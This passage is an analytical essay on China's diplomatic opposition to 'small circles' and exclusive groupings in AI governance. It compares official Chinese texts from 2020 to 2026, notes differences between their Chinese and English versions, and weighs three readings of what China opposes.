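# China's official opposition to "small circles" and exclusive blocs in AI governance

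## Where the phrase "small circles" comes from and who uses it

Chinese officials object to "small circles" in artificial intelligence (AI), their term for closed groups of states that make rules or share technology among themselves and leave other countries out. The foreign ministry made a typical objection on 16 November 2026, after the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on AI supply chains. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether the agreement would affect a coming meeting between the Chinese and American presidents, spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of all humanity, and that nobody in this field should draw lines by ideology or form closed, exclusive small circles. Mao did not name the declaration or any of its signatories, and said only that the two sides were in communication about the presidents' meeting.

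The scope of China's objection matters in practice because some proposals for preventing disasters with advanced AI start with an agreement among the few states able to build it, including China.

### The term and its English versions

*Xiao quanzi* (小圈子), literally "small circle", is an everyday Chinese word for a clique. In its internal rules, the Communist Party also uses it for factions of officials, which it forbids, so the word suggests misconduct. It is a pejorative term that governments do not use for their own groups.

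The English versions are milder and less consistent. The China News Service reporter Zeng (曾, 2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, quotes Mao's Chinese phrase in full as *fengbi paita de xiao quanzi*, "closed and exclusive small circles". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026), translates this as "exclusive groupings", omitting "closed". Mao also said in Chinese that China has *consistently* held this view (*yiguan renwei*), but the English transcript has only "believes". The official English texts of 2022 and 2023 use "exclusive groups". Anyone who searches English documents for "small circles" will therefore miss a good deal, and the omission of "consistently" matters a little in judging how fixed the position is.

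Officials and scholars also use several related phrases with slightly different meanings. "Camp-based confrontation" is about taking sides. Another ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, used it on 19 August 2026, when a reporter asked about a planned American letter to the signatories of a United States-sponsored statement on AI partnership. The letter would tell them that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". According to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), Lin answered that all countries have the right to choose partners that suit their own conditions and needs. He was objecting to Washington making countries choose, rather than to the existence of a group.

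"Small yard, high fence" is an American phrase that Chinese writers now use to criticize the United States. In Washington it meant strict controls on a short list of sensitive technologies, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, popularized it. In *Building "AI for Good" Community with Shared Future*, Zhu and Chen (2022) wrote that the United States had built such a yard against China in science and technology, and they listed it as one of the obstacles to agreement on AI governance.

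On 3 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Premier Li Qiang declared China's opposition to a "digital iron curtain", meaning a division of networks and technical systems into separate blocs. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports that Li also promised to respect other countries' legitimate concerns about cybersecurity. "Small circle" is the narrowest of these phrases because it concerns membership, including who decides which countries get in.

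### From the "Clean Network" to AI

The phrase was used in general diplomacy before Chinese officials applied it to AI. Xi Jinping, China's leader, warned against building "small circles" or starting a new Cold War in an online address to the World Economic Forum in January 2021, when he was speaking about world politics in general.

In technology policy, the complaint about exclusive blocs came before the phrase "small circles". In April 2020 Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, announced a "5G Clean Path", which required mobile data entering or leaving American diplomatic buildings to avoid equipment from suppliers that Washington distrusted, notably the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. On 5 August he expanded this into the "Clean Network", adding five lines of effort that covered telephone carriers, app stores, the apps on Chinese-made phones, cloud storage and undersea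 cables. *Announcing the Expansion of the Clean Network to Safeguard America's Assets* (U.S. State Department, 2020) presented the programme as a defence against "malign actors, such as the Chinese Communist Party". The app store part included removing Chinese apps from American stores, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law.

Much of this consisted of rules for American networks. But Pompeo also urged other governments to become "Clean Countries", according to a U.S. State Department fact sheet. That made the campaign look more like a group that countries could join only by distancing themselves from Chinese suppliers.

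Beijing's first replies were angry. Le Yucheng, a vice foreign minister, said in an interview that the United States was turning the internet into a "US-net" that served only its own interests. The remark appears in *关于美国禁用TikTok和微信以及“净网”计划的反驳观点* (2020), a digest of rebuttals from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Zhu and Chen also worked.

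Within weeks, on 8 September 2020, Foreign Minister Wang Yi launched a counter-proposal called the Global Initiative on Data Security. Its eight points included commitments to keep supply chains open, secure and stable, and not to steal important data, damage other states' critical infrastructure or conduct mass surveillance of other countries. Companies were not to install hidden access routes ("backdoors") in their products, and police who wanted data held abroad were to go through judicial assistance. An editor's note to *Translation* (2020), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, interprets several of these points as responses to American conduct, including the spying Edward Snowden revealed and American legal claims to data held overseas.

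The full text of *Upholding Multilateralism, Fairness and Justice and Promoting Mutually Beneficial Cooperation* (Wang, 2020) does not contain the phrase "small circle". In the speech, Wang accused "a certain country" of smearing others in the name of a "clean" network and of using security as a pretext to prey on foreign companies. He called this bullying and unilateralism, and proposed instead a set of data rules based on broad participation. But he also invited states to support the commitments "through bilateral or regional agreements", rather than insisting on a single worldwide forum.

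The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of the speech, *The Chinese Side Proposes a Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), omits the attack on the "clean" network. It keeps the eight points and the general principles, including a protest against double standards. This is only one case, but it shows that a minister can use a sharp phrase in a speech and the ministry can leave it out of the text it circulates, without any change in policy. The proposal also gave little detail. DigiChina later found that China's government filled in the particulars as it gathered partners.

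By the end of 2021, China was using part of the later formula in its statements on AI. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) opposed "drawing ideological lines" and stretching the idea of national security too far, and asked for the removal of man-made barriers in science and technology. Official Chinese texts on AI began to mention exclusive groups only in the next two years.

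### Whose words count for most

All these statements come from official or semi-official Chinese sources, but some carry more weight than others. The order below is a reasonable ranking, based on who is speaking and how much approval the words are likely to need.

1. An initiative in the top leader's name. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. When Mao listed China's efforts for reporters in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026), the Initiative came first, ahead of China's annual AI conference and its plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.
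2. A speech by the premier, who heads the government. Li's line on digital iron curtains reappeared at the foreign ministry's briefing the same day, together with most of the surrounding passage, so spokespeople evidently take their wording from above. A foreign minister's speech, like Wang's in 2020, belongs a step lower.
3. A ministry position paper, such as the one on military AI. The ministry controls the whole text and has time to weigh it.
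4. A conference outcome document, meaning a text issued in the name of a conference and not of one government. The chair's statement from the July 2026 World AI Conference, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), is a recent example.
5. A spokesperson's answer. It is official and goes on the record, but it is short, and it responds to whatever a reporter happened to ask.
6. State media. Xinhua, the state news agency, is a good guide to what officials said. Commentary by state media's own writers is weaker evidence, and even quotations vary. The business outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026), in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, relays a state television version of Mao's November answer whose closing words differ slightly from Zeng's, although the small circles are in both.
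7. A state-linked think tank. Zhu and Chen's article shows which arguments circulate near the government, but it commits nobody in office.

The outcome document's place is the most debatable. It may have the support of more governments than a position paper does, which gives it diplomatic weight, but it is weaker evidence of China's own views because guests may have influenced the wording. If a phrase is missing, China may have dropped it, or another delegation may have refused to accept it. A chair's statement is a partial exception, since diplomatic custom allows the chair to issue one without everyone's consent.

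Statements by higher-ranking officials are also not necessarily more specific. Leaders' initiatives rarely name a target, while a spokesperson answering a question about a particular agreement applies the general phrase to that agreement, even when, like Mao, the spokesperson avoids naming it. The briefings are therefore better evidence of when officials use the phrase and whether they still use it after conference texts have left it out, but they are poor evidence of what Xi would accept in a negotiation.

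### Kinds of grouping, and why AI favours small ones

A *club* is a small group of states that chooses its members and makes rules or shares benefits among them. One example is Pax Silica, a United States-led initiative of partner governments to secure the supply chains AI depends on. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, so "small" is relative. A *supplier regime* is a group of states that make a sensitive technology and coordinate what they export and to whom, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for nuclear materials and equipment. The members of an *alliance*, such as NATO, promise to help defend one another. A *universal body*, such as the United Nations, is open to every state.

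AI lends itself to clubs and supplier regimes because few states can make its most important parts. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, need very large numbers of advanced chips. American companies design most of those chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. The companies that train frontier models are mostly American or Chinese. An agreement among a handful of governments can therefore cover nearly all of the supply, and expanding it to more than 190 would add many negotiators but cover little more of the supply. Members of a small group also have something outsiders want, which gives outsiders a reason to accept the group's terms and members a reason to keep their place.

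American officials cite both security and rivalry as reasons for such a group. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who promotes Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that opponents were using AI supply chains for political coercion and that the United States meant to win the "AI race". The *Pax Silica Declaration* uses gentler language and bases the case on the members' shared need for a reliable supply chain.

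Governments outside the group object to this same concentration. In September 2026, Liu Bin, a Chinese assistant foreign minister, told representatives of 37 countries at a training workshop in Beijing that AI could make "the rich richer and the strong stronger". He warned against letting individual countries and a handful of companies monopolise AI resources, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). Chinese companies train some of the world's strongest models, but they still want foreign chips because they cannot get the same quality or quantity at home. A group that controls chips can therefore do a good deal without China, but a group that wants to set limits on frontier models would leave out one of the two main producers if it excluded China.

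Scarcity also lets a single supplier act without a group. On the day of Mao's answer, the American commerce department issued a rule requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would end up in China. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Singapore among the ten signatories of the declaration on supply chains, so joining the Americans' group did not exempt it from their controls. The next day a third spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned the rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying one country's law beyond its borders, but does not mention small circles.

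## What the official texts of 2022 to 2025 say

Between November 2022 and October 2023, Chinese officials opposed exclusive groups in four statements on AI. The two best-known documents that followed, the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, do not mention such groups. They use milder language about technology barriers and do not accuse anyone.

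The omission could be a sign that China has relaxed its position, or it could mean very little, since both later texts came out of conferences in Shanghai and officials kept using the old language elsewhere.

### Geneva and New York, November 2022 to July 2023

On 16 November 2022 Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a position paper on AI ethics to a meeting in Geneva of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Xinhua, 2022). The treaty limits arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Less than six weeks earlier, the United States had imposed its first broad controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

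China (2022) is mostly about ethics reviews, data quality and human control of AI. It asks governments to oppose "the building of exclusive groups and malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology only in its last part, on international cooperation. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, identifies this as one of two easily overlooked points in the paper that later became central to China's strategy. The other was that each country should regulate AI to suit its own conditions.

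The 2022 paper treats building exclusive groups and obstructing others as separate offences, so on a plain reading China would oppose an exclusive group even if it obstructed nobody. The paper does not define "exclusive".

The next text, *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), is much longer. China submitted it when the United Nations asked governments for proposals for its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in 2024. The submission covers internet access, data, human rights online and other topics, with AI near the end. The English version of the AI section says that states should not draw ideological lines and should refrain from "setting up exclusive groups to maliciously obstruct" the technological development of others. This wording merges the groups and the obstruction into one offence, with obstruction as the groups'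 purpose.

The Chinese version of the same submission still lists them as three separate acts, divided by the punctuation mark that Chinese uses between items in a list: drawing lines by ideology, building exclusive groups, and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. Chinese and English readers would therefore get slightly different ideas of what China opposes.

The submission also contains most of the other complaints in later texts. China accused a "certain country" of using science and trade as weapons. It asked states to keep supply chains open, secure and stable, and to stop stretching the idea of security to hold back other economies. It wanted the United Nations to lead in writing digital rules, with all member states taking part.

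Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, was blunter at a Security Council briefing on AI on 18 July 2023. He said that "a certain developed country", seeking technological hegemony, was trying to build "exclusive small clubs", maliciously obstruct others' technology and create artificial barriers (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). Huang reads this as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls, and no other reading seems plausible.

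Zhang then went further and opposed "various forms of exclusive clubs, decoupling and disconnection", without mentioning malice or obstruction. This is the broadest version of the objection in any of these texts, and it would cover any club that kept some states out. But it comes from an ambassador's speech, and Xi's own initiative, released three months later, did not repeat it in that form.

### The 2023 Initiative in Chinese and English

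Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit in Beijing for China's overseas investment programme. The day before, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip export controls to cover weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two weeks later, China attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

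China had already used nearly the same words about exclusive groups in its submission on the Digital Compact, so the new chip rule did not prompt the Initiative's sentence about them. The Initiative repeated an existing complaint with the top leader's authority. The chip rule did make the Initiative more pointed, and Huang found the timing striking.

In the English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The words from "to obstruct" onward can be called the *purpose clause*. The next sentence attributes barriers and broken supply chains to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text therefore addresses groups and export controls in separate sentences, and Mao and Guo also kept them separate in their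 answers of November 2026.

The Initiative also calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and for developers to share AI technology under open-source terms. China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI. This gives the United Nations a fairly modest role, and the text does not use "main channel", China's later phrase for that role.

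The Chinese text of the Initiative differs from the English in ways that affect the sentence on groups. The clearest difference is the word *eyi* (恶意), "maliciously" or "with ill intent". The Chinese text applies it both to obstructing other countries' AI development and to cutting off the global supply chain, while the English text leaves it out in both places.

In the sentence on groups, the omission changes the tone more than the meaning. A group formed "to obstruct" others already has a bad aim, so the English loses only the accusation of ill will. In practice, this could affect how American officials, who say they restrict chips for national security, defend themselves. They could answer the Chinese wording by saying that they bear China's AI industry no malice, even if they do slow it down. That defence would not work against the English wording, where the aim of obstructing is enough.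 Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept it in either language, given how often they complain about national security being stretched too far.

The omission matters more in the sentence on supply chains. In the Chinese version, China opposes *maliciously* cutting the chain, while in the English it opposes disrupting the chain through monopolies or coercive measures, with no mention of motive. The English commitment is broader, and possibly less convenient for China, which in August 2023 had started to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

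The purpose clause in the English version begins with "to", where the Chinese has only a comma. In a literal translation, China opposes drawing lines by ideology or building exclusive groups, maliciously obstructing other countries' AI development. The part after the comma could describe the groups' purpose, their effect, or one more thing that China opposes. Purpose or effect seems the most natural reading, because the sentence lacks the list punctuation used in the Digital Compact submission, but the Chinese doesn't rule out the third. The claim that China objects only to groups that hold others back therefore depends on the English "to", which has no exact counterpart in the original.

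The English Initiative may leave out "maliciously" to soften the text for foreign readers, but a hurried translation would explain the omission about equally well. The translators had kept the word in the 2022 paper and in the Digital Compact submission, so they knew how to translate it. But the English Initiative is loose in other places too. The Chinese text requires suppliers of AI products to accept the legal jurisdiction of the countries they sell to, and the English omits this, although it keeps the duty to obey local laws. The Chinese text also opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate opinion, while the English mentions only the use of AI technologies.

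The ministry left both versions unchanged. In November 2025, China sent its main AI texts, in both languages, to a United Nations commission on science and technology (China, 2025). They included the 2023 sentence, which still had "maliciously" in Chinese but not in English.

### The Shanghai texts of 2024 and 2025

The World AI Conference, a large annual trade fair and diplomatic event in Shanghai, issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* on 4 July 2024 (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). The declaration does not mention exclusive groups or ideological lines. It also omits the Initiative's references to monopolies, coercive measures and broken supply chains.

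Two phrases in the Declaration resemble the earlier complaint about exclusive groups. The participants agree to "avoid technical barriers", in a sentence about sharing research and distributing AI infrastructure fairly. They also oppose "discriminatory and exclusive data training". The Chinese adjective for "exclusive", *paitaxing* (排他性), described groups of states in 2023, but here it describes how developers train models on data. The Declaration does not define exclusive training. It may mean training on data that leaves out some languages and cultures, or on data that others cannot get.

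The Declaration supports equal rights as firmly as the Initiative does, and it goes further on the United Nations, supporting the organization's role "as the main channel" in AI governance. It drops the accusation against exclusive groups, but one could argue that the larger role for the United Nations makes up for this. A state that wants the United Nations to be the main channel has grounds to object to rival rule-making bodies without accusing them of anything. However, the word "main" still allows for other channels.

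The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) followed on 26 July 2025, again from the Shanghai conference. Its thirteen points range from clean power for data centres to the use of AI in public services. Under the plan, countries need to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The Chinese term, *jishu bilei* (技术壁垒), is the same as in 2024, so the change from "technical" to "technology" is only in the translation. The verb did change, from avoiding barriers to removing them, which implies that they already exist.

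The Action Plan also calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". This wording implies that governments may keep sensitive technology to themselves, which seems inconsistent with the general demand for openness. The plan does not say who decides what is sensitive.

The tone changed between 2023 and 2025. By a crude count of the English texts, China or the conference "opposes" something four times in the 2023 Initiative, once in the 2024 Declaration and never in the 2025 Action Plan.

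Three days before China released its 2025 plan, the White House published its own AI Action Plan. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in July and August 2025* (2025), the American plan aimed at unchallenged technological dominance, proposed a partnership of "like-minded countries" under American leadership, and criticized governance efforts at the United Nations and elsewhere. This was an obvious provocation, but the Chinese plan contains no response to it. China had presumably finished most of the text by then, but could have quickly added a line about exclusive groups.

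In a speech the same day, Premier Li Qiang warned that a handful of states and firms could turn AI into an "exclusive game", and mentioned shortages of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent, the Cyprus Mail reported. He did not name the United States. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) also quotes the phrase as "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", so the English word "exclusive" should not be given much weight.

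The Saudi newspaper Okaz printed a fuller version in Arabic, in which the warning is conditional. Li said that key resources and capabilities are now in the hands of a few countries and companies, and that if countries resort to technological monopoly and controls, AI will belong to those few alone. This is a complaint about concentration, which one rich country could bring about without any partners. It overlaps with the complaint about exclusive groups but is not the same, so the phrase "exclusive game" does not prove that the 2023 language survived in 2025.

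The table sets out the six elements across the seven texts. The entries for Li's speech come from press reports.

| Text | Exclusive groups | Ideological lines | Technology barriers | Equal rights | Role of the UN | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics position paper, November 2022 | Yes | No | No | No | None stated | No |
| Digital Compact submission, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, but "technological monopoly" | Rights for all states | Leading role | Yes |
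| Security Council remarks, July 2023 | Yes, as "exclusive small clubs" | No | Yes | Equal access | Central coordinating role | No, but "decoupling" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "barriers" | Yes | Framework for talks on an institution | Yes |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Main channel | No |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | Main channel | No |
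| Li Qiang's speech, July 2025 | Not reported; "exclusive game" | Not reported | Monopoly and controls | Yes | Not reported | Chip shortages |

The equal-rights entry for Li's speech rests on w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing* (2025), which quotes a Reuters report.

In 2024, the official texts dropped the complaint about exclusive groups along with those about ideological lines, supply chains, monopolies and coercive measures. If China had changed its mind about exclusive groups in particular, the other complaints would probably have stayed, so their removal together suggests a decision about tone.

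### Why the phrase is missing

China did not withdraw the 2023 sentence and sent it to the United Nations again in November 2025. Officials also continued to treat the Initiative as the basic text. At that year's Shanghai meeting, Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, credited it with giving AI governance a blueprint and a direction. Cai (2024), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* that the Shanghai Declaration was meant to extend and implement the Initiative's principles. On that view, the Declaration's drafters did not need to repeat every line of the Initiative. Cai still lists opposition to ideological divisions among the distinctive features of China's approach.

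Repetition is cheap in diplomacy, however, and the Declaration does repeat other parts of the Initiative, so something probably made this part unwelcome.

Perhaps foreign participants would not have accepted it. The Declaration repeatedly uses the phrase "we agree", and a participant whose government is allied with the United States, or depends on American chips, might not want to join in condemning American partnerships. The official account of the 2024 opening, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), attributes the Declaration to the conference. Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, describes the 2025 plan as "jointly initiated by China and global partners".

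It is hard to identify any foreigners who accepted the two conference texts, and neither text names a government that approved it. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu lists nine hosts of the 2024 conference, all Chinese, from the foreign ministry to the Shanghai city government. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists both texts under its own "Positions", next to the 2023 Initiative. *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (Zhu, 2024), written for a Shanghai news outlet, described the Declaration as "representing China's stance". The hosts may well have considered what would embarrass their guests, but there does not seem to be any evidence that a guest negotiated the wording.

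There is some support for a related idea, that China was courting Western visitors in 2025. Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon took part in that year's World AI Conference. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reported more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions, including 12 winners of honours such as the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize. Attacking American-led groups would have been awkward with American companies attending.

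This explanation works less well for the other years. The foreign guests the ministry named in 2024 were the president of Brazil's supreme court, the head of the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded, and the head of the United Nations industrial development agency. None represented a Western government. In 2026 the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports representatives from 102 countries and international organizations. Yet the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) does not mention exclusive groups either. It calls for equal rights, stable supply chains and a central role for the United Nations, and it describes the "fragmentation" of AI governance as a concern without attributing it to anyone.

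The theory of foreign consent also has trouble explaining the chair's statement, which did not need the guests' agreement. Xi's own speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is even harder to explain, because nobody else had to approve it and it still did not mention exclusive groups. Xi did oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and said that AI should not be a solo performance by one country, but this reproach was milder than Zhang's language in 2023. At the same conference, governments signed the agreement setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and China wanted members for it. China probably had more reason to court developing countries than the West, including governments that deal with both Beijing and Washington and would prefer not to hear one attack the other.

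The remaining suggestion is that the accusation moved into speeches. In July 2024 Ma Zhaoxu, the vice foreign minister, addressed the conference that issued the Declaration. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) reports that Ma strongly opposed attempts to monopolize AI resources, dictate rules unilaterally or "create exclusionary alliances". Foreign guests could hear this language in his speech, although it did not appear in the Declaration.

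Li's opening speech that year was calmer and accused nobody. Li asked countries to keep industrial and supply chains secure and stable, which the Declaration does not mention. A Xinhua commentary on the 2024 conference rejected the "small yard, high fence" two sentences before quoting the Declaration's line on avoiding technical barriers. Yao (2026), in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, similarly reads the chair's statement as expressing concern about monopoly by a few countries or groups. Such commentary at least suggests that Chinese readers recognize the old complaint about exclusive blocs in the more polite wording.

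In their 2025 speeches, Chinese officials objected more to a few countries keeping AI for themselves than to exclusive groups. In a speech that September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that AI governance must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". China's *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, a statement to the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, also warns against monopoly by a small number of countries. Both are similar to Li's phrase "exclusive game".

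Zhang had made the accusation in a speech before the Initiative existed, and it later reappeared in writing, so it did not simply move into speeches. On 22 July 2026, five days after Xi's mild keynote, the foreign ministry published *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It warns against "exclusionary arrangements" and states that "international governance should not be replaced by small-circle governance". China issued the paper in its own name and did not have to accommodate foreign guests. The paper covers AI along with the rest of cyberspace.

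However, texts in China's own name do not always contain the phrase. The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan of September 2024, which China reprinted in its 2025 submission, does not mention exclusive groups. It offers developing countries training, joint laboratories and help with infrastructure. China seems to leave the accusation out of documents in which it is hosting or offering something, and to include it when stating a grievance. This explanation fits most of the record, but it is a guess from a handful of texts, and a foreign veto could still have played some part in 2024 or 2025.

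Drafts of the two Shanghai texts would help explain why the phrase "exclusive groups" is missing. If an early version of the Declaration included it and a foreign delegation asked for a change, the need for consent would explain the omission. If the hosts' first draft already lacked the phrase, one can say only that they guessed what guests would accept. To test whether China left it out to court the West, one could look at texts China agrees with governments that share its complaints. The phrase should reappear there if Western guests were the only obstacle. A paper from Beijing on AI governance alone, issued outside any conference and containing no offer to other countries, would show whether ministry drafters still use "exclusive groups" when they have no guests to accommodate. The cyber paper is the closest example so far.

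## What makes a group exclusive in the Chinese sense

The 2023 Initiative is still the most authoritative text in which China opposes exclusive groups on AI, but neither it nor the related texts define "exclusive". Its only sentence on the subject opposes three things: drawing an ideological line, forming an exclusive group, and obstructing other countries from developing AI. Whether a planned club would count as exclusive depends largely on whether the part about obstruction limits the other two.

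### The line, the group and the purpose

An ideological line sorts countries by political system. Two sentences earlier, the Initiative grants equal rights to all countries regardless of their "social system", which in Chinese diplomacy usually refers to the difference between socialist and capitalist states. A rule that only democracies may join a group would draw such a line. A government could also draw one on its own, by refusing to sell to countries it considers authoritarian. The Initiative joins ideological lines and exclusive groups with "or" in both languages, so a group can be exclusive without being ideological, such as a cartel of chipmaking states with very different political systems.

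The Chinese word for "exclusive", *paitaxing*, literally means "excluding others". Almost every organization does that to some extent, so the word presumably means something narrower here. It may mean that outsiders have no way to join. Mao's answer of November 2026 suggests this, if "closed" was more than emphasis. The 2026 chair's statement, which Jiemian printed, includes the matching requirement that the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization "shall be open to all countries". By that standard, a group of ten could be acceptable as long as an eleventh country could join. But American officials could reply that their groups are also open to any state that meets the conditions. The argument would then be about which conditions are fair, and the only condition the Chinese texts rule out is ideology.

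The purpose clause is harder to interpret, because it could limit which groups are meant or only describe them. A law against forming companies to evade tax does not affect most companies, because the purpose is part of the offence. But if a mayor denounces street gangs "terrorizing shopkeepers", the phrase only describes what gangs do, and nobody would expect the mayor to welcome a gang that left shopkeepers alone.

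The English version of the Initiative resembles the tax law. China had also used "to" five months earlier in the English version of *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), so the wording is probably not one translator's slip. China also gave the English wording official standing by sending the Initiative to the United Nations Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023), which the United Nations circulated with the Initiative marked "Original: English". Other governments can therefore fairly hold China to the words "to obstruct".

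The Chinese text is closer to the mayor's remark, with only a comma before the words about obstruction. The next sentence, on supply chains, is built the same way, with one act, a comma, then "maliciously" and a second act. The translators joined those two acts with "and". If they had done the same in the sentence on groups, the English would have no purpose clause. Zhang's Security Council speech of July 2023 is similarly ambiguous. In one English version, building clubs and obstructing others are items in a list, while China Daily has "exclusive small circles, maliciously obstructing" other countries, where the words after the comma could describe what the circles do.

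The drafters were probably thinking of American chip controls, which both excluded and obstructed, and may never have considered a group that did only one. Even if the clause is a real limit, it may protect few groups in practice, because someone has to judge their purpose. In the same speech, Zhang accused the unnamed developed country of acting under "various excuses", and an official who treats stated aims as excuses can infer a group's purpose from the fact that it excludes others.

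### Three ways to read the objection

The texts support at least three rules about which groups China opposes:

- On the *obstruction reading*, China opposes a group only if it holds back other countries' AI development. Who belongs to it doesn't matter.
- On the *closed-membership reading*, China opposes any group that picks its members, whatever the group does.
- On the *UN-only reading*, China opposes any rule-making on AI outside the United Nations, however many states take part.

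The purpose clause is the main support for the obstruction reading. The neighbouring sentences also fit it, since they are about developing AI, sharing it and keeping supply chains intact. Huang similarly interprets the Initiative as an effort to protect China's own access to AI. In a parallel case, the 2023 digital governance paper accepts that two states may agree on access to each other's data, provided they do not infringe the judicial sovereignty and data security of a third. Such an agreement can exclude other states as long as it does not harm them.

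The 2022 ethics paper supports the closed-membership reading by treating exclusive groups and obstruction as separate offences, as does Zhang's opposition to "various forms of exclusive clubs". A text from the November 2023 internet conference in Wuzhen, published by China Daily (2023) three weeks after the Initiative, also opposes "closed and exclusive small groups" without mentioning their purpose, and lists technology blockades separately. It is weaker evidence on AI because it concerns cyberspace in general. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who briefed the Security Council at the same meeting as Zhang, explained the 2022 paper in China Daily by arguing that no "rich or ideological group or club" should monopolize AI. This extends the complaint to clubs of the wealthy, but "monopolize" describes what a group does rather than who can join.

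China evidently has no general rule against closed groups, so the closed-membership reading is far too broad if taken literally. In 2020 Wang invited states to support China's data rules through bilateral or regional agreements, which also leave most countries out. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, praises the forum of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states as "an important platform", even though no sixth state can join it. Nuclear weapons are a special case, however, and a widely ratified treaty determines which five states qualify.

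The best evidence for the UN-only reading is the demand in the 2023 digital governance paper that states write international rules through consultation "among all Member States under the auspices of the UN". But that passage covers cybersecurity, data and online platforms, and the paper's AI section calls only for broad participation and broad consensus. Later statements, including Ma's speech in New York in September 2025 and Ambassador Jia Guide's remarks in Geneva in July 2026, refer to the United Nations as the "main channel" for AI governance. The foreign ministry summarized Jia's remarks in *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026).

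Of the three readings, this one has the least textual support. The word "main" allows for other channels. Similarly, the 2025 white paper warns that exclusive rules made by blocs "cannot replace universally accepted international norms", which limits the status of such rules but perhaps does not forbid making them. The wording also varies. Eleven days after Jia spoke of the main channel, Xi asked countries to recognize the "important role" of the United Nations, a weaker phrase in both languages.

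Mao's formula of November 2026, as Yicai relayed it, has no purpose clause, which is a problem for the obstruction reading. But the omission seems more likely to be a spoken abbreviation than a new policy of opposing closed groups as such. The Wuzhen text had already left the clause out in 2023, so the longer and shorter versions have coexisted almost from the start. Mao also presented the view as long-standing. The question was about an AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had signed, and Beijing would probably take its obstructive purpose for granted.

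The obstruction reading may best describe what China's government has committed itself to in writing, but the omission still matters in practice. Spokespeople have a shorter formula that also covers groups that obstruct nobody, so those groups can't count on escaping criticism.

### The separate right to develop AI

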